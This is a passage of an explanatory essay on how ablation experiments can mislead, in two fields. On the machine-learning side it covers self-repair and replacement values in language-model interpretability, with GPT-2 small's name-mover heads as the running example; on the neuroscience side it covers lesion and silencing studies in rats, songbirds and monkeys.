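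Later in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they replaced a layer's output with its output on another prompt from the same task, later layers made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLPs normally reduce the score of the model's top answer.

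In 2024, Callum McDougall and colleagues explained one of GPT-2 small's negative name-movers. This head suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared in the text. When an ablation makes the model less likely to predict "Mary", the head suppresses "Mary" less.

The same year, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for the mechanisms of self-repair by ablating individual heads, resampling from ordinary text rather than from a single task. One mechanism comes from the network dividing the final residual stream by its overall size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, every remaining contribution grows. Another involves a small number of late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

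### Conditional co-ablation

These researchers all found the compensating components by removing something and seeing what changed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this method into a systematic search and tested it on the backups in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name-movers lowered the margin between "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, although the direct contributions to the margin changed far more.

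| | Intact model | Without the three name-movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads' contributions don't add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.) Judging the name-movers by the 0.28 would greatly underestimate them. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Neuroscientists look for this superadditive pattern in double lesions.

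Conditional co-ablation scores each remaining head by how much more it matters once a chosen primary set, S, is gone. For head u,

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S is gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model).

Each effect is the full list of changes in the model's logits, and E measures its size. Specifically, E is the variance of those changes, weighting each word by the probability that the intact model gave it, averaged over prompts. A shift that raises every logit equally therefore counts as zero, since it leaves the probabilities alone. The subtraction is essential because it discounts heads that were important all along. (It also adds up all of u's interactions with the members of S, which matter for dividing credit.)

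Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to detect without removing S first. In their construction, the output is

base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w,

where w is the signal that produces the answer, q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. A second component, n, also has an activation of 1 but is connected to nothing.

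In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Removing b or changing it slightly therefore has no effect, and the same is true of n. The two components have the same activations, ablation effects and gradients (the output's response to a tiny change), so any score based on these measurements must rank them equally. If S is removed, q becomes 0 and the bracket equals b, which is still 1, so the answer doesn't change. Removing b as well now eliminates the signal, while removing n still does nothing, so the backup b gets a positive score and the irrelevant component n gets zero.

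In this idealised case, b contributed nothing to the answer while S was present, as the null result indicated. The result did not show whether b could contribute under other conditions.

The proof covers only those three measurements, and real backups are easier to spot. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already contribute a little in the intact model. From the end of the sentence, they also give the correct word, "Mary", an average of 0.19 of their attention, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups very well, although a researcher has to know what to look for.

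The team used several methods to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set. The figures below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
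| Effect of removing the head after the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the right heads. The team searched 5,000 random trios and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall disturbance to the output. Removing these trios gave an average score of only 0.40. The method is not precise enough to use as a detector without further checks, because only four of its top eight heads, and six of its top 20, were documented backups.

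The test might also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of five backups using only measurements from the intact model, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that list.

To check that the backups repair the answer, they removed the name-movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by 0.57 more than removing the name-movers alone. Removing the name-movers thus lowers the margin by about 0.85 if the backups can't respond and 0.28 if they can. Freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random heads, though the results for random heads varied a great deal.

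Evidence from beyond this one circuit is weaker. The score was positively related to measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests on different groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the method chose made an incomplete circuit more complete than adding random heads did. Adding heads that play a similar role is a tougher comparison, and the method's choices did better than those in five of the eight models.

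### Counterweights that were there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair is a drop in opposition from later components. On their account, some of these components always oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, so the answer partly recovers without any backup component switching on.

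To test this, Ahmad and colleagues needed to turn a signal down gradually. They gave four language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Their dose scale measures how much of the core's signal is left. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement shown and a′ its activation on the partner statement. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then corresponds to a dose of

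λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces its activation with the one from the paired statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, setting the neuron to 4, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, so besides removing the difference, it pushes the neuron twice as far from the midpoint towards "false" as the false statement does.

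Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution of later units at several doses. A unit's contribution, E, is how much of the verdict's margin disappears when the unit takes the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core's signal at the same strength in both. Across doses from 1 to −1, the contributions followed roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. Units with a negative slope are called counterweights, and those with a positive slope are called relays. For one neuron in the model Mistral, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and almost zero at −1. Removing the core's signal halves how strongly the neuron pushes against the correct verdict.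 A researcher who compared only the results with and without that signal might describe this as repair.

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 were unresolved. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted them better, so the linear law is an approximation. It also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off.

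A counterweight can support the right answer. Another unit in Mistral has a negative slope but contributes about +0.22 to the verdict in the intact model and about +0.30 once the core's signal is gone. The backup name-movers also contribute more when the core does less, so the distinction between a backup and a counterweight is not always sharp.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, varying the signal in two of the name-movers. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The head that McDougall and colleagues had identified as a suppressor had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

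One of the other three had a curved response, apparently because it was reacting partly to the suppressor. When the team controlled the suppressor along with the name-movers, the response became linear. As with the bottle, holding another variable fixed revealed a hidden dependence.

The main experiments cover only one kind of question, and only the point where the model gives its verdict. The team also chose the later units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the 52 to 16 split doesn't show how common counterweights are in general. They acknowledge that a unit could still be unconnected to the signal in the intact model and activate only under ablation.

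### Switch or slope?

The switch account explains how a component can be undetectable by every ordinary measurement and then become indispensable, while the counterweight account explains why repair varies so much from prompt to prompt. A standard ablation writes in the same value each time, but the dose depends on the prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues applied mean ablation to the two name-movers, the typical dose was close to 0 for both, but for one of them, 40% of prompts received a dose outside the range −1 to 1. Uneven doses could therefore account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported.

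Removing a component can also have little effect without any backup taking over, because the component may trigger its own opposition. For example, a name-mover attention head promotes "Mary", which triggers a suppressor head to push "Mary" down. Removing the name-mover removes its support for "Mary" along with some of the opposition, so the net effect is small.

Conditional co-ablation looks for heads whose effects grow after the first ablation. A head that opposes the answer strongly at first and weakly afterwards has a shrinking effect, so it would rank low even though its weaker opposition helps the answer recover. The table of direct contributions suggests that weaker opposition accounts for much of the recovery. After the name-movers were removed, the eight backups gained 1.11, while the other 133 heads, which include the suppressor, gained 1.17, mostly because their combined contribution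 stopped being negative.

Weakening the primary components in small steps can show whether backup components switch on at a threshold or compensate gradually. A threshold response should stay flat at first and then rise, whereas gradual compensation should begin with the first step. Gong and colleagues ran such a test, scaling down all three name-movers together.

| Share of the name-movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
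|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Further loss of margin from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The backups respond in almost equal steps from the start, which looks much more like a slope. But these are averages over eight heads, and heads that switched on at different thresholds could average to a similar line. Curves for individual heads are better evidence, and the seven that Ahmad and colleagues fitted in GPT-2 small were close to straight.

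L10.h6, a backup head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, is the most promising candidate for a real switch. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant head because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name-movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in the same head when they varied two name-movers and left the third alone. The experiments differ too much for their results to contradict each other. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues exchanged signals between prompts and measured its total effect. Weakening all three name-movers in steps and plotting this head's response separately would show whether it switches on or had been responding too weakly for Ahmad and colleagues to detect.

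## Does the damage show what the component carried, or how it was removed?

The damage often shows both. Ablating a component in a running network means replacing its output with another value, because later components still need a number as input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The harm may come from losing what the component carried, from the replacement value, or from both. Brain lesions raise the same problem, because cutting out an area, poisoning its cells and silencing it for an hour disturb the rest of the brain in different ways.

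### Four replacement values

Zero, mean and resample ablation would each upset the central heating in a different way. Suppose the boiler burns harder as the hall sensor's reading falls. If an engineer disconnects the sensor and feeds the controller a zero, the boiler runs at full power and the hall overheats. If she feeds in the sensor's average reading, the boiler gives steady, moderate heat, and the hall is too cold in January and too warm in May. If she feeds in a reading from last July, the boiler stays off in midwinter. In optimal ablation, she would try many fixed numbers and keep the one that holds the hall closest to its usual temperature over the year.

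*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the resulting harm into two kinds. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. All four replacements delete today's temperature. The zero also spoofs, because the controller receives it as a reading from a freezing hall.

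It helps to split a component's output on an input x into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average output over some set of inputs and δ(x) is the departure from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only δ(x), which is why *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats them as tests of different kinds of importance. Resample ablation keeps μ and swaps in the δ of another input.

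| Value written in | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? | Zero may be far from any value the component normally takes |
| Mean | Does it matter that the output varies with the input? | It preserves any steady contribution, and the average itself may never occur |
| Resample | What happens if the component carries another input's content? | The wrong content can do damage of its own |
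| Optimal | How well could the network do if this output had to be the same for every input? | It preserves any steady contribution |

If a component outputs +5 for "yes" and −5 for "no", and the two are equally common, its average output is 0. Mean ablation would then replace its output with 0, a value that the later components had never received. The average also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over.

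Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimises the average difference, measured by a loss function L, between the ablated network's predictions and the intact network's:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(network with a written in, intact network)].

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement chosen without regard to the current input can do less, because a randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them beats the best one. A constant carries no information about the input, so optimal ablation already removes everything the component carried about it. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

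Li and Janson measured how much of the damage came from the replacement value in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage under the standard methods came from the replacement value. They also compared each method with a more careful substitution, in which the replacement came from the same sentence with different names. The ranking of components by optimal ablation matched that benchmark best, with a correlation of 0.91, against about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

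Optimal ablation is still unsuitable for some questions. If a component's output never changes, the best constant to replace it with is its usual value, so the measured damage is zero even if the network would fail without the component. A researcher who wants to know whether a component can be deleted to save computation needs zero ablation, even if zero is an unnatural output for that component.

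The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered performance on a test of school mathematics problems by 40.6%, while replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%. Mean ablation keeps the steady part of the heads' output, so losing that part can't explain most of the harm.

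*Through the Looking Glass* also found that zeroing and resampling agreed to within seven percentage points when its researchers removed the components that their method had linked to a prediction. When they instead kept only those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The figure is higher with zeros partly because zeroing deletes the components that opposed the answer, which can raise the answer's logit above its level in the intact model.

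Realistic values can also cause problems, because a value that is normal on one input may conflict with the rest of what the network has computed about another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions push a network's activity outside its natural range. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this is harmless if later components ignore the unnatural part, but pernicious if that part activates a pathway the network never normally uses and the pathway happens to produce the result the researcher predicted. In a real network, researchers usually have no independent way to tell which has happened.

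### Twelve neurons that hardly change

For the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected in Qwen3-0.6B, the result clearly depended on the replacement value. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Using their values from other questions about capital cities instead changed the lead by about 1% or less. This held whether the other question had the same correct letter or a different one, and whether he used one question's values or an average over several.

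This happened because the neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Replacing them with their values from another question therefore changed almost nothing, while replacing them with zeros removed a large and nearly constant signal. The model's answer depended on that signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about Paris or any other particular question.

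Most of the usual checks would not have revealed this. The comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons were unusual, but not why. Ablating the group also lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions, but a signal that is the same for every question would transfer to new ones too, so this result could not rule one out. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options, and that consistency might have aroused suspicion. Writing in values from other questions settled the matter.

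All the replacement values in that control came from capital questions in the same two-option format, so the swap would have preserved any information those questions share. For instance, the neurons might distinguish multiple-choice questions from ordinary prose. Replacing their values with ones taken from ordinary prose would test this.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with the huge activations in LLaMA2-7B. Setting these activations to zero badly damaged the model, but setting them to their average values did no significant harm. They compare the activations to bias terms, the fixed numbers that many networks add at each layer whatever the input.

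### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives a formula that covers these results. Assume that the components' contributions add up to a score and that the sign of the score decides the answer. Let c(x) be one component's contribution on input x. If a researcher replaces that contribution with some value r and the other components don't respond, the score changes by

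r − c(x).

In activation patching, r is the component's contribution on the donor input, the one that supplies the replacement. In zero ablation, r is 0. So on the receiving input,

change from patching = c(donor) − c(receiver)

change from ablation = −c(receiver).

Patching measures the difference between a component's values on two inputs, and ablation measures the value itself. Either measurement can be large or small, whatever the size of the other.

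Suppose two components each contribute −1 to a network's score on the receiving input and +3 on the donor. On the receiving input the score is −2, and the network answers "no". Patching one component changes its −1 to +3, which raises the score to +2 and changes the answer to "yes". Ablating one component instead leaves a score of −1, so the answer is still "no". A researcher who only patched would conclude that either component is enough to change the answer, while one who only ablated would call each dispensable.

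A constant component gives the reverse pattern. Suppose it contributes −3 on both inputs and a second component contributes +1 on the receiving input, so the score is again −2. Patching the constant component replaces −3 with −3 and changes nothing, but ablating it leaves a score of +1 and flips the answer.

| Component changed | On the receiver | On the donor | Score when intact | Score after patching | Score after ablation |
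|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two matching components | −1 | +3 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| The constant component | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Yavuz's 12 neurons fit the second row. Khemais stresses that the pattern in the first row can occur without self-repair. A component may look important under patching and dispensable under ablation because the two methods measure different quantities, so the mismatch alone is not evidence that a backup has become active.

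Khemais found the first pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Each question came with a marker showing whether the next token was the key to look up or a coded version of it. Patching the first layer's MLP from a plain question into a coded one flipped the answer in 85% of cases and moved the output a median of 104% of the distance to the donor's output. Yet when he removed the relevant signal from the weights feeding that MLP, the network still answered 57% of coded questions correctly. Nearly all its errors came from looking up the coded token as if it were plain, so the ablation had damaged the decoding and left the lookup intact.

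The formulas are exact only if the other components behave as before. Khemais shows that ablating an attention head generally changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, because the head's output is part of the MLP's input. In his experiments, the larger this interaction was, the less accurately the simple model predicted the edited network's behavior.

### Wrong content or missing content?

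Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turn the disagreement into a measurement. They take a component and run two tests on the same prompt. In one they swap in the component's output from another prompt, and in the other they set the output to zero. For each test they square the change in the margin, average over many prompts and divide by twice the margin's normal variance. (The scaling comes from Sobol indices, a statistical method for working out how much each input to a calculation contributes to the variation in its result.) Subtracting the zero score from the swap score gives

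δ = swap score − zero score.

A positive δ means that wrong content does more harm than missing content, and a negative δ means the opposite.

In the additive model, suppose a component's contribution has mean μ and variance σ². Swapping in its contribution from a randomly chosen prompt has an average squared effect of 2σ², and zeroing it has an average squared effect of μ² + σ², so δ is positive exactly when σ² is greater than μ². For example, a component that contributes −1 on half of all prompts and +3 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. The average squared effect is 8 for swapping and 5 for zeroing, so δ is positive. For a component fixed at −3, swapping has no effect and zeroing has a squared effect of 9, so δ is negative. Yavuz's neurons, which barely vary around a large average, would also have a strongly negative δ.

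Guo and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs while the model recalled facts. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model correctly ranked "Yahoo" first. When they replaced the first MLP's output at the last token with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, this MLP ranked first of the 24 components by the swap test, but only ninth by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the answer and 13th by a gradient-based estimate. Swapping its output did 2.3 times as much damage as zeroing it, on their squared scale. Swapping also did more damage than replacing the output with its mean, but the difference was smaller.

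Varying what the two prompts had in common also showed what kind of content the swap disturbed. When both prompts asked for the same kind of fact, such as someone's citizenship, the first MLP's swap score fell from 0.214 to 0.081. When they shared a subject but asked for different kinds of fact, it fell only to 0.172. So at the last token, this MLP mostly carries information about the kind of fact requested. The attention layer that retrieves the fact, near the end of the network, showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject.

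These roles are specific to the task. When the model had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, δ for the first MLP became negative, and late attention layers had the largest positive values. The method also has the weaknesses of both its tests. Guo and colleagues chose each donor prompt from the ten most similar in margin and in how strongly each layer contributed, to keep the swapped values realistic. They admit this reduces the problem of unnatural states but doesn't eliminate it. They tested only one-token answers and intervened only at the last token.

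### How surgeons remove brain tissue

A surgeon who removes tissue by suction may also cut nerve fibres passing through it. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe how this misled researchers about the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Monkeys that had lost it to suction struggled to relearn which object earned a reward after the experimenters switched the rule. Monkeys that had lost it to a toxin, which kills cells but spares passing fibres, relearned normally. Removing a small strip by suction to cut the fibres caused the same difficulty, so the original deficit had come from disconnecting other areas. Both the suction and toxin groups had trouble adjusting their choices after eating their fill of one food, so the area itself seems to matter for updating what a food is worth.

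Even a clean lesion can disturb distant tissue, which neurologists call diaschisis. In Parker's small simulated circuit (*Neurobiological reduction*, 2022), changing one neuron altered the activity of another that it wasn't directly connected to, because the effect travelled through feedback. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing part of a monkey's visual cortex with light also affected neighbouring neurons, making some less responsive and others more so.

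### Rats and songbirds

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows that temporarily silencing part of a brain area can disrupt a skill that survives the area's permanent destruction. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, muscimol, the rats' performance collapsed. Rats whose motor cortex they had permanently destroyed, over a much larger area, performed the skill normally when tested five to ten days later, so the collapse under muscimol was not good evidence that the skill depends on the motor cortex. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team discovered the discrepancy after accidentally damaging one rat's motor cortex during an injection.

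The team looked for the cause in zebra finches, because researchers know much more about the circuit for birdsong. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to time the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs broke down and resembled both the babbling of young birds and the songs of birds with no HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. Yet birds that had permanently lost Nif sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later.

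The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC regained its old pattern of activity over the next few days. A simulation suggested that without Nif's input, many HVC neurons didn't reach their firing threshold, so the chain of activity that times the song slowed or broke off. In the simulation, the chain ran to the end again once each neuron had adjusted its own sensitivity.

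Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs the area's activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. They call an area instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult bird's song. In this it resembles Yavuz's neurons, whose steady signal supported the answer without specifying it.

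### Shock or compensation?

Many neuroscientists interpret the same kind of discrepancy the opposite way and trust sudden silencing more, because it leaves the brain little time to compensate. Bell and Bultitude give an example from eye movements. Monkeys recover from losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but not from losing both, which suggests two independent pathways. But when researchers numbed the superior colliculus and immediately stimulated the frontal eye field, the stimulation failed to produce an eye movement about half the time. Apparently the pathways are not independent at first, and one takes over from the other only after a delay. Bell and Bultitude conclude that temporary methods best show an area's immediate contribution, though they also warn about effects on distant areas.

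Behaviour that fails after silencing but survives a lesion fits both accounts. Neurocritic (2015), in *This Week in Neuroblunders*, quotes the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof describing both, and adds that neurologists have known about recovery after brain damage for well over a century. To choose between the accounts, researchers need to know what happened during recovery.

Otchy and colleagues have good evidence that Nif did not store the details of the finches' songs. Each bird recovered its own song, quirks included, too quickly to have relearned it, and HVC returned to its earlier activity. If Nif had stored those details, they should have been lost with it. HVC did compensate in a sense, but it recovered its own function rather than taking over whatever Nif had been doing.

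The case for the rats is weaker, because nobody had identified the circuit that produces the lever presses. Their paw movements did keep their old form without practice in between, which is evidence against a new strategy. But the answer may differ for other tasks. Neuroscience News' *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* describes mice that stopped reaching for food when researchers silenced their motor cortex, though they went on licking and grooming. Mice with permanent lesions there could still reach, but they tended to swing the whole limb at the food instead of steering the paw as they had before. If the researchers had counted only successful grabs, they might have missed this loss.

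## Can a component track an outcome perfectly without being needed for it?

A component's activity can match an outcome on every trial even if the outcome would be the same without the component. The lamp on a boiler glows whenever the radiators warm up, but removing the lamp doesn't make the house cold. The pump also runs whenever the radiators warm up, so someone who only watched couldn't tell that heating the house requires the pump but not the lamp.

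### How a perfect correlation can mislead

Suppose a signal S is 1 on half of all trials and 0 on the rest, and that an outcome Y and a component C both match it every time. The obvious explanation is that C passes the signal on:

S → C → Y

Turning C off would then abolish the outcome. But C could instead be a side branch of the real cause, like the lamp:

C ← S → Y

It could be receiving feedback from a decision, D, that the system has already made:

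S → D → Y

D → C

Or it could duplicate another component, C′, with either one being enough to produce the outcome:

S → C → Y

S → C′ → Y

In all four arrangements, S, C and Y are all 1 on half of the trials and all 0 on the others, so the correlation between C and Y is exactly 1. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish between the arrangements, because all four would produce the same recordings. Recording ten thousand trials instead of a hundred would only give a more precise estimate of a correlation that is the same in all four.

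Interventions give different results.

| Arrangement | Y when S is 1 and a researcher turns C off | Y when S is 0 and a researcher turns C on |
|---|---|---|
| C passes the signal on | 0 | 1 |
| C is a side branch | 1 | 0 |
| C receives feedback | 1 | 0 |
| C duplicates C′ | 1 | 1 |

The side branch and the feedback arrangement give the same results because nothing leads from C to Y in either. A researcher could tell them apart by holding D at 0 and seeing whether C still follows S.

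Real correlations are rarely perfect, which helps a little. If C sometimes differs from S by chance, a researcher who has recorded both can check which one Y follows on those trials. But something unrecorded might have influenced both C and Y. Timing also helps, because activity that begins after a decision can't have caused it. But feedback can arrive quickly, and many things besides the decision affect when a neuron fires.

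Neuroscientists face these problems whenever a neuron's firing predicts an animal's choice. They measure how well it predicts the choice with choice probability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026), researchers first took a high value to mean that the neuron influenced the decision, but later work favoured feedback from the decision to the neuron. A third possibility is that something else, such as a recent reward, influences both.

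Hou and colleagues tested for signals that come from outside a brain area. They recorded local field potentials, electrical signals from many cells at once, in two visual areas of monkeys (MT and V4). These signals partly reflect an area's input, so they persist when a drug stops the local neurons from firing. The team compared choice probabilities before and after silencing, on trials where the monkeys performed equally well. For signals between 30 and 70 hertz, the average choice probability barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. The silenced neurons could not have been passing this information on, so it must have reached them from elsewhere. Slower signals partly reflected whether the monkey had been rewarded on the previous trial, which is consistent with an outside influence on both the activity and the choice.

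By contrast, silencing reduced the choice probability of faster signals, from 70 to 150 hertz, from 0.521 to 0.501, which is chance. Hou and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal role. But it is weaker evidence for such a role than the slower signal's persistence is against one, because silencing would also remove a signal that local firing produced but that had no effect on the choice. Silencing also made the monkeys worse at their tasks, which shows that the areas matter, but not that fluctuations in this signal altered the choices.

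Neural activity that follows a trained monkey's choices can also look like a response to the stimulus, because those choices usually match the stimulus. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (2017) compares two brain areas in monkeys that were judging their own direction of movement. Neurons in both areas seemed to prefer particular directions, but this preference came mainly from sensory input in one area (MSTd) and mainly from the monkey's choice in the other (VIP).

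### Why area LIP became a test case

Area LIP seemed an unusually good candidate for where a monkey makes decisions, because its neurons' firing changes faster when the motion the monkey is judging is stronger, as a running total of the evidence would. *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes two decades in which researchers studied decisions by recording from LIP and interpreted its activity using theories of decision-making.

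Katz and colleagues tested this interpretation. Their two monkeys watched about a second of motion, made up of seven short pulses of varying strength, then answered by looking at one of two targets. For the LIP recordings, one target lay in the part of the visual field that the neurons covered, while the motion appeared elsewhere. The team calculated choice probability from repeated showings of exactly the same motion, so that differences in firing could not come from differences in the stimulus. Choice probability averaged 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

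The team then injected muscimol at the sites where they had found the most typical neurons. They used electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing, and estimated that the silencing extended about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. Silencing MT caused a large loss of sensitivity that was consistent over six sessions. Over 21 sessions, silencing LIP left sensitivity intact and had no measurable effect on any preference for one target or on how much weight the monkeys gave to early and late pulses.

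The same injections changed another behaviour, so an ineffective injection is unlikely to explain the result. When two targets flashed up and the monkeys could look at either, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite side of the visual field. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas were compensating, and found no change in performance within or across sessions. In six further sessions they placed both targets on the affected side, where the other hemisphere would be less able to help, and again found no clear impairment.

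MT's weak correlation is easier to reconcile with its large effect than it may seem. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons whose random fluctuations are independent and equally large. For n such neurons, the correlation between any one of them and the average is

1/√n,

which is 0.1 for 100 neurons. Silencing the whole group would nevertheless destroy the decision. A single neuron elsewhere that received a copy of the average would correlate with it perfectly and contribute nothing. Choice probability also leaves out MT's most useful property, its response to differences in motion, because it compares only trials on which the motion was the same. Real neurons' fluctuations are not fully independent, so the formula is only a guide.

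### The reply: a bias that fades

Danique Jeurissen and colleagues suspected that unaffected neurons had compensated for the silenced ones. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, they mapped the extent of the relevant LIP neurons in each of four monkeys, then silenced as much of that region as they could in one hemisphere. They estimated that they silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz's team had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol, while in the fourth, a virus had made the neurons sensitive to a drug that the team could inject under the skin.

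In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80% to 100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500. This decline within sessions was clear in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session. The other monkey showed no such trend, but the team varied its dose between sessions, which may have hidden one.

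Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout, so it had not recovered. At the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys chose between two pieces of fruit that an experimenter held out, one on each side. They still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. So they had overcome the effect of their neglect on the task they had been practising, but not their neglect of the affected side in general.

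The within-session analysis included only sessions that began with a statistically significant bias. Choosing sessions by a high first measurement can make later measurements look like a recovery, so the analysis may somewhat exaggerate how much the bias faded. This problem doesn't affect the decline from session to session.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". LIP mattered at first but was not necessary, because the monkeys later chose normally without it. A researcher who tested only the last hundred trials would have seen no effect and might have concluded that LIP had never contributed. It is unknown how the monkeys compensated. A spared part of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere or another area with similar neurons could have taken over.

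### What the two teams still dispute

Compensation might explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. Their sessions had a median length of 409 trials, so a whole-session average would include many trials on which the monkeys had already recovered. But this doesn't explain why they saw no trend within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections left many relevant neurons active, which would make the initial effect weaker and the recovery faster. In one of their own sessions, a much smaller injection than usual had no effect on the monkey's choices.

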